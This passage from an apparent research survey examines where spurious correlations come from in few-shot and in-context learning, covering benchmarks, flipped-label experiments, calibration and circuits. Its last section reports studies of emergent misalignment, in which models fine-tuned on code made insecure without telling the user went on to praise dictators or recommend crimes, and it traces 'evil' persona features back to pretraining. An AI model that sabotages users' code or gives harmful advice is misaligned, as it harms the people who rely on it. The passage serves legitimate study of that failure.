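Large encoders are much more accurate but still sensitive to the background. With CLAP, an encoder trained to match sounds with captions, ProtoNet's accuracy was 95.3% in matched tasks and 87.0% in shifted ones, so its error rate almost tripled. SpurAudio's mixtures were not in these encoders' pretraining data, which are also unlikely to link pigs with church bells in particular, so the support set is the more plausible source of that link.

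The same CLAP features produced a gap of 1.8 points with one head and 13.7 with another, so the gap depends heavily on how the head uses the support set. It also depends on the encoder. ProtoNet's gap was 8.3 points with CLAP and 13.0 with AudioMAE. But these encoders differ in architecture, training method and data, so the comparison doesn't show that a correlation in the pretraining data caused the difference. Proto-LP's advantage also depends on the encoder. With Wav2Vec 2.0, whose features separated these sounds poorly, Proto-LP's gap was 11.1 points and ProtoNet's was 11.6.

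Abu Ayoub and colleagues explain the gaps by the length of the feature vector. In a ProtoNet encoder, adding a background reduced the average length from 83 to 59, while similarity in direction to the clean class average fell only from 0.938 to 0.928. They conclude that heads that ignore length are more robust, but the evidence is mixed. Baseline++, which ignores length, had about half the gap of the ordinary linear head with the four-layer network (6.0 against 12.7 points), but a slightly larger gap with ResNet-12 and all four large encoders. Matched and shifted tasks also both contain backgrounds, so a loss of length that every background causes cannot fully explain the difference between them.

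They also exchanged heads between encoders trained with different few-shot methods. Putting the Baseline++ head on an encoder trained with an ordinary linear head raised accuracy considerably, and putting a linear head on the Baseline++ encoder lowered it. These effects were similar in matched and shifted tasks, so they mainly show which heads and encoders work well together. A swap that reduced reliance on the background should help more in shifted tasks than in matched ones.

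### A benchmark aimed at the pretraining classes

In *MetaCoCo*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to place the spurious correlation in the classes used for pretraining. They searched the web for phrases such as "dog on grass" and collected 175,637 images of 100 classes in 155 contexts. They used the 64 classes with the most images for pretraining and 20 others for testing.

To measure spurious correlations, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to compare each image with the name of its class. The average similarity was 0.142, lower than in any of 17 existing datasets, which ranged from 0.164 to 0.266. They interpret the low score as a sign of strong spurious correlations. But a small or partly hidden dog would also lower the similarity, and the score does not measure whether dogs appear on grass more often than other animals do.

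In MetaCoCo, few-shot methods did better when the support images and queries shared contexts than when they did not. Like the SpurAudio results, this shows that the methods rely on context within a task. Measuring how much pretraining contributes would require a second network pretrained on the same classes with balanced contexts, which MetaCoCo does not include.

The benchmark includes a rare retest of the causal adjustment proposed by Yue and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues added it to four methods in 1-shot and 5-shot tasks. Accuracy fell in six of the eight comparisons, with changes ranging from −0.7 to +1.0 points and averaging −0.1. The adjustment is supposed to help most when context is misleading, so this result counts against the claim that it removes bias from misleading context.

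### Before and after the labelled examples

Comparing a model's answers before and after adaptation is a more direct way to find the source of a bias. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) did this with RoBERTa-large in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They placed a blank between two sentences and compared the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no" there, so the model could classify whether the first sentence implies the second without labelled examples. They then fine-tuned it on 16 to 512 examples per label.

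The spurious feature was word overlap, which McCoy and colleagues had shown to mislead BERT on sentences such as "the lawyer followed the judge". The table compares ordinary test data with test sets that contain many examples where word overlap suggests the wrong label. Scores are F1 for QQP and PAWS, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and accuracy in percent for the other datasets. Fine-tuning used 512 examples per label.

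| Test set | No labelled examples | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ordinary) | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| HANS (counterexamples) | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| QQP (ordinary) | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| PAWS (counterexamples) | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |
| SNLI (ordinary) | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Scramble Test (counterexamples) | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at the ordinary tasks and worse on all three special test sets. The average HANS score understates how strong the shortcut became. The model came to answer "yes" to almost every HANS pair whose sentences share all their words, so its accuracy on those pairs reached 100% when "yes" was correct and fell below 10% when it was not.

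The decline was gradual as the number of examples grew. Training longer on the same examples did not have this effect, so Utama and colleagues attribute the shortcut mainly to the amount of data. They note that the training sets contain few or no counterexamples to the overlap rule. In this case, adding more labelled examples of the usual kind made the bias much stronger than it had been in the pretrained model.

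Pretraining may still have contributed by making word overlap easier to extract than the core feature. Lovering and colleagues found that a model needs more counterexamples when the spurious feature is the easier one to extract.

The penalty in the last column keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. The model minimises

L = α L_FT + (1 − α) (λ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L_FT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its pretrained value, λ sets the strength of the penalty and α balances the two parts. This recovered between a third and three quarters of the loss on the special test sets and cost at most 1.6 points on the ordinary ones. The benefit on HANS was greatest with medium-sized training sets, such as 32 examples per label.

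The same penalty would probably be harmful if the bias came from pretraining. Planted biases survived transfer in the experiments of Salman and colleagues, and keeping the model close to its pretrained weights would help preserve them.

Comparisons of this kind sometimes suggest that the bias comes from pretraining. Before Gui and Ji did any fine-tuning, GPT-4o already did worse on deduction problems that contradict common sense, so that bias cannot have come from their labelled examples. RoBERTa-large is also far smaller than current language models, where the balance between the two sources may differ.

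### Crossing the two sources

In *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning* (2021), Luo, Wei and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of pretraining from those of the new task. They cropped miniImageNet photographs by hand to leave little more than the object. Then they pretrained networks on either the original or the cropped photographs and tested them on both kinds. The table shows the accuracy of one of their two classifiers in 5-way 5-shot tasks.

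| Pretraining photographs | Original test photographs | Cropped test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.73% | 66.75% |
| Cropped | 60.85% | 68.65% |

Cropping the test photographs helped both networks, but it helped the one pretrained on cropped photographs almost twice as much. Luo and colleagues infer that the network pretrained on original photographs had learned to rely on backgrounds and made too little use of objects. However, that network did slightly better on original test photographs. They attribute this to the crop-pretrained network's lack of training on complex scenes. The crop-pretrained network fell furthest behind on dogs that fill only a small part of the picture.

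Cropping changes the object's size as well as the background, so the two effects are hard to separate. Luo and colleagues also cropped the support images and queries together. None of their conditions has a support set in which the background predicts the label, so the experiment cannot compare an inherited association with one learned from the examples.

A full two-by-two experiment would take the pair of networks described in the previous section, one with biased and one with balanced pretraining, and adapt each to both a biased and a balanced support set. Lions and the test breeds of dog should be new to both networks, so the biased pretraining pictures would link other big cats to savannah and other dogs to lawns. The biased support set would show lions and dogs on their usual backgrounds, and the balanced one would show every combination. Researchers would then change only the backgrounds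 of the queries and measure how much more often the classifier answers "lion" on savannah. The results might look like this, in percentage points:

| | Balanced support set | Biased support set |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced pretraining | 5 | 30 |
| Biased pretraining | 15 | 60 |

In this invented example, biased pretraining alone adds 10 points and a biased support set alone adds 25. If the two effects added up, the last cell would be 40. The additional 20 points are an interaction, which would mean biased pretraining makes a classifier more likely to adopt the same correlation from its support set.

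Adding a support set with plain backgrounds to the experiment would show how much inherited bias remains when the examples contain no evidence about it. A third network, pretrained on images without savannahs or lawns, would show whether a classifier can rely on a background it hasn't learned to recognise.

Audio would be a convenient place to start, because the method behind SpurAudio can produce any combination of foreground and background. But researchers would need many training runs. If the bias score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, as R2D2's accuracy did, three runs per cell would give the interaction a standard error of 2 × 6/√3, or about 7 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take 36 runs per cell.

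## Can examples in a prompt overrule what a model learned in pretraining?

In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights, so demonstrations can't remove a pretrained association, only change how much it affects the answer. In the experiments below, they often reduce its effect, sometimes to almost nothing. The size of the reduction depends on the model, the task they demonstrate, and whether they include counterexamples to the pretraining prior.

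### Averaging over possible tasks

A common account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference about which task the prompt contains. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that most documents keep to one subject and format, so a model must infer early what kind of document a text belongs to in order to predict it well. Short biographies, for example, often give a person's name and then a nationality. If a prompt pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian" and then names Marie Curie, the model infers the pattern and answers "Polish".

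In symbols, the prediction is

p(y | D, x) = Σ_θ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D, x),

where D is the set of demonstrations, x the query, y a possible answer and θ a possible task. The model averages the answers that the different tasks would give, and the demonstrations determine how much weight each task gets. Compared with the task θ* that produced the demonstrations, any other task θ has the relative weight

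[p(θ) / p(θ*)] × exp(n r(θ)).

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and r(θ) is the average log ratio of a demonstration's probability under θ to its probability under θ*. If r(θ) is negative, the weight of the wrong task θ shrinks exponentially as n grows.

In the earlier calculation, each counterexample divided the odds in favour of the background rule by 9. By the same calculation, sixteen demonstrations with eight counterexamples would divide those odds by 9⁸, or about 43 million, enough to overcome almost any pretraining prior.

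Xie and colleagues prove that a model will infer the right task from enough demonstrations, but only if the pretraining text contained that task. If the task's prior probability, p(θ*), is zero, no number of demonstrations can help. Ordinary text rarely labels good reviews "negative", so a prompt that does so must overcome a very low prior. The proof also requires the tasks to differ enough to outweigh the prompt's unusual format, in which one example may end with "German" and the next begin with "Mahatma Gandhi", a transition not found in biographies.

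They tested the theory by training small networks on artificial documents, each generated from a hidden task. As predicted, accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. Larger networks also learned better from demonstrations than smaller ones that were equally good at predicting the pretraining text. The theory does not explain this, because it covers only the pretraining data.

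### Departures from Bayesian inference

Real language models follow this account only roughly. Falck and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that a Bayesian learner must have when the order of the examples carries no information. If such a learner extends its prompt with examples it generates itself, its predictions should not change on average, because those examples add no information about the task. The models passed this test over short continuations, but their predictions drifted over longer ones.

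The order of demonstrations also affects predictions when it should not. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, gave models equal numbers of demonstrations with the usual labels and with the labels swapped, so that "positive" meant a bad review. The demonstrations with the usual labels came first, last or alternated with the others. The models leaned towards whichever labelling was closer to the query, whereas a learner that weighs all its examples equally would make the same predictions in all three cases.

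A Bayesian learner could also favour recent examples if it expected the task to change partway through a document, as the subject of ordinary text often does, so the order effect rules out only the simplest version of the account. Researchers still find the account useful for describing large models. For example, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses it to explain both the effects of demonstrations and the effects of directly changing a model's internal activity.

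### Demonstrations with flipped labels

Researchers can directly test whether demonstrations overrule pretraining by flipping the label of every demonstration. Each one then contradicts the usual meaning of the label words, which serves as the spurious feature in this test. Researchers still score the model's answers against the true labels of the queries, so a model that ignores the flipped demonstrations keeps its high accuracy, while one that follows them perfectly scores close to zero.

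Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test with 16 demonstrations per class on several tasks, including film-review sentiment and hate speech detection. With all the labels flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer to more than three quarters of the queries. Accuracy for the original GPT-3 models, with up to 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50%, the level of guessing. Small models hardly changed their answers. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override the prior emerges with scale, even though larger models presumably have stronger priors.

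They also replaced the label words with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning to overcome. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's PaLM models better at learning what "foo" and "bar" stood for but worse at following flipped labels. With flipped labels, the ordinary PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, whereas the instruction-tuned versions never fell below guessing. Instruction tuning doesn't always stop models from following flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT family.

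Kossen and colleagues disagree that large models fully override the prior. They tested the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families with as many demonstrations as fitted in the prompt, and recorded the probability of each label as well as the final answer. The models' accuracy at predicting the flipped labels rose well above chance, but they remained less certain than with the usual labels, and this gap levelled off instead of closing. For Falcon-40B on film reviews, average prediction entropy was 0.39 higher with flipped labels, on a scale where 0 is complete certainty and 0.69 is an even split between two labels. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped when the prompt contained few demonstrations, but made no difference when it contained many.

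The models could learn new rules from examples. Kossen and colleagues also asked them to tell which of two members of the research team had written a private message. All but one of the models did better than guessing, although the messages could not have been in the pretraining data. When good and bad reviews were labeled "A" and "B", the models learned equally well whichever label went with the good reviews. They learned these arbitrary labels more slowly than the usual ones but faster than the flipped ones. Pretraining therefore seems to make it harder to learn a rule that contradicts it than one that is merely new.

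The levelling-off has at least two possible explanations. The pretrained association may keep contributing to every answer, or the model may have learned to treat the flipped task as unreliable because swapped labels in ordinary text are often mistakes. A Bayesian learner would also stay uncertain in the second case. These models could also fit far fewer demonstrations in a prompt than current ones can, so the experiments cannot show whether hundreds more would help.

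### A measure that is always zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that models of this size cannot learn flipped labels from examples in the prompt. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across thousands of predictions, but any model would score zero, even one that followed the flipped labels perfectly. The paper defines the rate as the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, and those two labels are always different.

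The paper's figures for agreement with the flipped labels are more informative. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped answer to 52.6% of the queries in one set of film reviews and 51.6% in another. Without demonstrations, it had classified more than 90% of the reviews correctly, so it would have agreed with the flipped labels less than 10% of the time. Eight demonstrations moved the model about halfway from its prior to the new rule, so its answers matched the original and flipped labels about equally often.

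The effect had also not clearly reached its limit. One flipped demonstration lowered the model's accuracy on these reviews by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Krishna Kumar used at most eight demonstrations in total, compared with the 32 that Wei and colleagues used in a two-class task. Eight demonstrations were not enough to make the model flip its answers reliably, but the results don't rule out that a model of this size could learn to do so from more.

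Flipped demonstrations can also have effects unrelated to the rule they demonstrate. When Llama had to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, its accuracy was 40.6% without demonstrations, 71.6% with flipped ones, and 78.4% with correct ones. The model must have learned something useful from the flipped demonstrations other than their labelling rule, perhaps about the kind of question or the form of the answer.

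### Interference that accuracy does not reveal

Even when a prompt determines the answer, some of the association from pretraining can remain. Wang (2026) measured this in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, using definitions instead of demonstrations. A prompt might define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The test compares the probability of "forest" with that of "hospital", a word usually associated with "doctor". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class".

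In one example, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct preferred "forest" by 8.0 nats when the defined word was "doctor" and by 16.8 when it was "class". One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in the odds, so the model strongly preferred the defined answer in both cases, and an accuracy test would have shown no difference. Such interference averaged between 1.3 and 2.7 nats in each of the 11 models in the study.

Interference was greater when the model usually preferred the old associate more strongly, except when the prompt redefined a word as its opposite. Each additional nat of prior preference went with only about 0.1 nat of additional interference, compared with the 1 nat expected if the prior simply added to the evidence from the definition. A clear definition thus seems to suppress most of a word's old associations, leaving a small part that depends on how strong they were.

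### When the demonstrated labels win outright

Demonstrations in a prompt can completely overrule what a model learned in pretraining, even when the model is small. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters whether short descriptions fitted a dog or a cat. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12% in every model and zero in four of them. With balanced demonstrations, it was between 51% and 86%.

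These models are about the size of those that only half followed flipped labels. Copying a label is easier to learn than reversing what two labels mean, because the model does not have to connect the label with the description. That may be why the models copied so readily. With eight "cat" labels, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on dogs was zero, but with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, it was 42%.

Liu then used a mixture of five nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex". The four models tested gave these labels 42–67% of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. According to the paper, this contradicts the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian learner should learn nothing about the task from varied nonsense. That conclusion depends on what counts as a task. Eight lines that end in nonsense words are good evidence that the next line will too, even if they contain no information about dogs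 and cats. The abrupt change in Qwen3-8B also fits a Bayesian learner, since one exception refutes the rule "always answer cat".

The network still contained the correct answer. When Liu decoded the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B as if they were the last ones, they gave the right animal almost 100% of the time, even when every demonstration had the wrong label. The later layers then overrode that answer. In Pythia-1B, replacing the output of the attention components in three layers with their output for a balanced prompt restored 98% of the lost probability. So the demonstrations kept what the model had learned about dogs from reaching the answer, but didn't erase it.

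### A peacock with three legs

The closest test to the problem of the animal and its background uses pictures that contradict what a model learned in training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, showed models images such as a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs are visible, a model often answers "2", the usual number for a bird. They wanted to find out whether such models can't count the legs, or can count them but rely on what they learned about peacocks.

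They use the same formula as Xie and colleagues, but sum over ways of answering the question. One way is to recognise the animal and recall its usual number of legs, and another is to count the legs in the picture. Both give the right answer for an ordinary peacock. If demonstrations shift weight from recalling to counting, accuracy should rise mainly on pictures where the two methods give different answers.

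The benchmark has five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. It contains 650 ordinary images and 510 edited ones that conflict with the usual answer. An image generator also produced or reproduced the ordinary images so that the two groups would not differ in style. Two people checked every image without knowing the intended answer.

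With 16 demonstrations, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B rose 27.2 percentage points on the edited images and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version rose 15.1 points on the edited images and fell 1.6 on the ordinary ones. Without demonstrations, the smaller model got about 13% of the ordinary images wrong, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain the contrast. The table gives the change on edited images for each task, in percentage points.

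| Task | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 |
| Colour | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 |
| Shape | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 |
| Direction | +8.5 | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 |
| Spatial relation | +1.2 | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 |

The five gains for the largest model average about 23 points, not 27.2, and the paper does not explain the difference. Both figures are far above the change on ordinary images. The smaller models had weak or mixed results, including some losses. Small models may make little use of what the demonstrations contain. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels of 32 demonstrations in a simpler version of the tasks, the largest model's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at about 63.5%.

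Models of about 30 billion parameters from four other families also improved, by 11.5 to 30.3 points on ordinary and edited images combined. But answers often still reflected the prior. On edited leg-counting images, 16 demonstrations raised accuracy from 4.2% to 35.8% for Qwen3-VL 32B and from 21.3% to 70.1% for Google's Gemma-4 31B. The demonstrations also made both of the larger Qwen models 6 to 7 points worse at counting the legs of ordinary animals.

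The results for direction are harder to interpret because all the edited images in that task show objects facing up or down, and none of the ordinary ones do. The demonstrations may have helped partly by making the model more likely to give these two unusual answers.

### Counterexamples or a clearer task?

The demonstrations in these experiments mixed ordinary images with edited ones that contradicted the usual answers. A prompt with eight edited images among its 16 demonstrations gives far stronger evidence against a pretrained association than a random sample of photographs would. The main results therefore do not show that ordinary examples can correct such an association.

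Another experiment suggests that counterexamples are not the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL 32B different kinds of demonstrations before asking it to count animals' legs. These are its accuracies on ordinary and edited images combined.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| 16 on counting legs | 54.4% |
| 16 on counting plain shapes | 43.5% |
| 16 on naming animals' colours | 34.6% |
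| 16 on counting legs, with the images blanked out | 28.4% |

Demonstrations of counting plain shapes gave about half of the full gain, although they show nothing about how many legs animals have. They presumably made it clearer that the task was to count what is in the picture. A prompt can thus weaken a prior by specifying the task better, which a support set used to train a new last layer cannot do in the same way. The other half may come from the counterexamples or from demonstrations that look more like the query. A set of 16 ordinary animals would help separate these two explanations, but the paper does not report one.

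Wang and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors inside the models by identifying the parts of the image representation that stood for the animal, such as "peacock", and hiding them while the model produced its answer. Without demonstrations, this raised the leg-counting accuracy of Qwen3-VL 32B from 32.1% to 46.3%. Hiding the same number of other parts lowered it to 28.2%. The animal's identity was therefore causing some of the errors. With demonstrations, the model also paid less attention to those parts and more to the legs.

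Demonstrations did not reliably improve a skill the model lacked. In pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no prior about animals could interfere, demonstrations helped with some numbers and hurt with others. If a model relies on the background because it cannot recognise the animal, counterexamples in the prompt will probably not help much.

### How a model reads the labels in its prompt

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters use demonstrations to classify sentences. The work depends mainly on attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. With arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", the process in Qwen3-4B has four main steps:

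1. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, for example "complaint", to the position of the label that follows it.
2. The model works out the class of the query.
3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers look for labels stored with the same class and copy them towards the answer.
4. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label. Without them, the model favours that label too much.

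Another signal, which tracks whether any label has appeared more than once, also controls the readers. If no label has repeated, the readers mostly read the first word of the prompt and copy nothing useful. When every label in a prompt was different, Qwen3-4B answered with one of the labels only 10% of the time, compared with 67% for Llama-3.2-3B. One example per class may therefore be too few to make some models use the labels at all.

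Gao and Gao tested these steps by moving internal signals between pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect. In Qwen3-4B, the output of just twenty readers carried 60% of the difference between two such prompts. They then used labels with their own meanings, such as "animal" and "food", and compared the usual labels with flipped ones. If R is the part of the model's preference that follows the demonstrations and P is the part that follows the meaning of the words, the preference for the demonstrated label is R + P with the usual labels and R − P with flipped ones. The table gives the averages in nats for four sizes of Qwen3, each with twelve demonstrations.

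| Parameters | Demonstrations (R) | Word meaning (P) | P/R | Preference with flipped labels (R − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 | +1.05 |

Both parts grow with the size of the model, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster. The two cancel out in the smallest model, while in the largest the odds favour the flipped label by almost 3 to 1. Wei and colleagues found the same trend, but in much larger models, and even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but parameter count alone clearly doesn't determine whether a model can follow flipped labels.

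The heads that suppress the meaning of the label words may explain part of the trend. Their combined effect was 1.7 nats in the smallest model and 4.0 in the largest. However, this evidence comes from only four models in one family, and many other things change with size. Instruction tuning made both R and P about 2.5 times larger in the 4-billion-parameter model. Their ratio stayed almost the same, so the balance did not shift towards the prior.

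Word meaning mostly influences the answer through a route outside this circuit. Demonstrations therefore compete with the pretrained association rather than replace it, which is consistent with Kossen and colleagues' finding that models remain uncertain when labels are flipped.

The circuit also suggests why more demonstrations may stop helping. In Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, each reader divides a roughly fixed amount of attention among the labels of the matching class, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. A Bayesian learner would instead add the evidence from each new example to the total. If this fixed limit holds more generally, the evidence from demonstrations would level off while the influence of word meaning remained. Gao and Gao studied only simple two-class tasks with short sentences, so the limit may not apply to longer prompts or harder problems.

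### Favoured label words and calibration

Models can also favour an answer regardless of the query. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, identified three such biases in GPT-3. The model tends to choose the label most frequent among the demonstrations, the label nearest the end of the prompt, and words common in its pretraining text. Only the last comes directly from the pretraining data, while the other two depend on how the user composed the prompt.

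Their correction, contextual calibration, measures the bias by replacing the query with something that has no content, such as "N/A". Any preference the model still has must come from the demonstrations or from pretraining. In its simplest form, the correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty query:

q(y) ∝ p(y | D, x) / p(y | D, "N/A").

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for "N/A" and 0.6 for an actual review. The corrected scores are 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "negative". Rescaled to add up to 1, they give "positive" a probability of 0.39, so the answer changes from "positive" to "negative". It changes because the model gave "positive" a lower probability for the review than for "N/A".

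Later methods mainly change how they estimate the bias. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, since a model may also favour a label because of the texts' general subject. Batch calibration estimates the bias from a batch of real queries. This avoids artificial inputs, but if most reviews in a batch really are positive, it may also remove part of a correct preference for the positive label.

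*Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) adjusts the model's weights before it sees any demonstrations. With eight examples per class on DBPedia, a topic classification task, this adjustment raised RoBERTa-large's in-context accuracy from 92.9% to 94.2%. The adjustment also raised accuracy after fine-tuning on the examples, from 97.3% to 98.8%.

Contextual calibration cannot remove most of the associations discussed in earlier sections. For a given prompt, it changes the odds between two labels by the same factor for every query. A model that associates savannah with lions favours "lion" only when the query mentions or shows savannah, and an empty query does not trigger that preference. Dividing the odds of "lion" by a constant would make the model less likely to give that answer for every query, including those with a lion on a lawn.

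Calibration also has limits when the bias does come from the labels in the prompt. In Liu's experiments, a gap of about 40 percentage points remained after calibration between prompts with identical labels and prompts with balanced ones. Including at least one example of each class is a simpler precaution, and it partly restored accuracy in Qwen3-8B.

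## Why can a few narrow examples change a model's behaviour broadly?

In the cases so far, a pretrained association misled a model about the task its examples demonstrated, but examples can also change what a language model does on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

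*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original experiment used fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, not few-shot learning. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Later experiments produced a similar effect with only a few examples in a prompt, though not in every model.

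### A narrow rule and a broad one

The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act as a harmful character". Nothing in the examples settles which rule is right, just as a photo of a lion on the savannah doesn't settle whether to classify by the animal or the background. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises one common account, in which pretraining favours the broad rule. On this account, a model learns from pretraining text to simulate many characters, and later training makes it play a helpful assistant. Insecure code fits a malicious or subversive character better than a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on it shifts the model towards such characters.

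Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.989 for "helpful assistant", 0.010 for "harmful character" and 0.001 for "helpful assistant who sabotages code". Thousands of examples of insecure code all but rule out the first. The other two, one broad and one narrow, fit the examples equally well, so they keep their starting ratio of 10 to 1, and the probability of "harmful character" rises to 0.91.

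*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the broad and narrow solutions and found that fine-tuning reaches the broad one much more easily, judging by measures of efficiency and stability.

### The same code for a security class

Betley and colleagues also ran a control experiment with the same insecure code, in which the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. A helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a teacher, so these examples do not rule out the first character in the calculation above.

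The control does not always remove the effect completely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated it with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they added to the questions a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. With the same note, a model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers. In GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3%.

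They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which are counterexamples to the rule "always act as a harmful character". Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they used a system prompt to request answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%. The counterexamples had apparently taught the model an intermediate rule, "act as a harmful character when the request looks like programming".

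Nadaf's results with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, are less clear. The first training step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. But after 375 steps, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for the others. The educational control therefore did not work in this model, at least as measured by its answers.

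### What pretraining contributes

If the broad rule comes from pretraining, the harmful character should already exist in the model before fine-tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for it in saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from different stages of pretraining. They defined an "evil" direction as the average difference between the model's internal activity when it wrote as an evil character and when it wrote as a harmless one. They could extract such a direction after only 0.22% of pretraining, and adding it to the finished chat model's internal activity made that model's answers more evil.

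Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning uses structure of this kind. In Qwen2.5-14B, he identified a small set of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing these directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing the directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the intervention did not separate the broad rule from the narrow one. Nadaf extracted the directions from a model that had already had assistant training, so it is unclear whether they came from pretraining.

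To trace such features to particular kinds of text, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment in four models. Many of the documents they found were about villains, domination and manipulation. This correlation doesn't show that such text produced the features, and the documents came from an open collection that may differ from the models' pretraining data.

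Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same content did, in up to 10.8% of answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on such pairs may attach an existing character to the assistant's role, which a web page about a villain does not do. They could not tell whether the format or the machine-written style made the difference. Style is probably not essential, since Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment with human-written answers to chemistry questions. Answers with the most downvotes had more effect, but even those with the most upvotes had some, which is hard to explain by a harmful character.

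### Eight examples in a prompt

Afonin and colleagues (2025) first showed that a few examples in a prompt can also cause broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the misalignment rates in that study were 2–17% for examples of bad medical and security advice and zero for insecure code. Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between safety training and the model's tendency to follow the context.

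Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested what kind of context is needed. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. The same text appeared in one condition as the assistant's answers to earlier questions and in the other as excerpts from documents. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the 35 questions furthest in topic from the examples.

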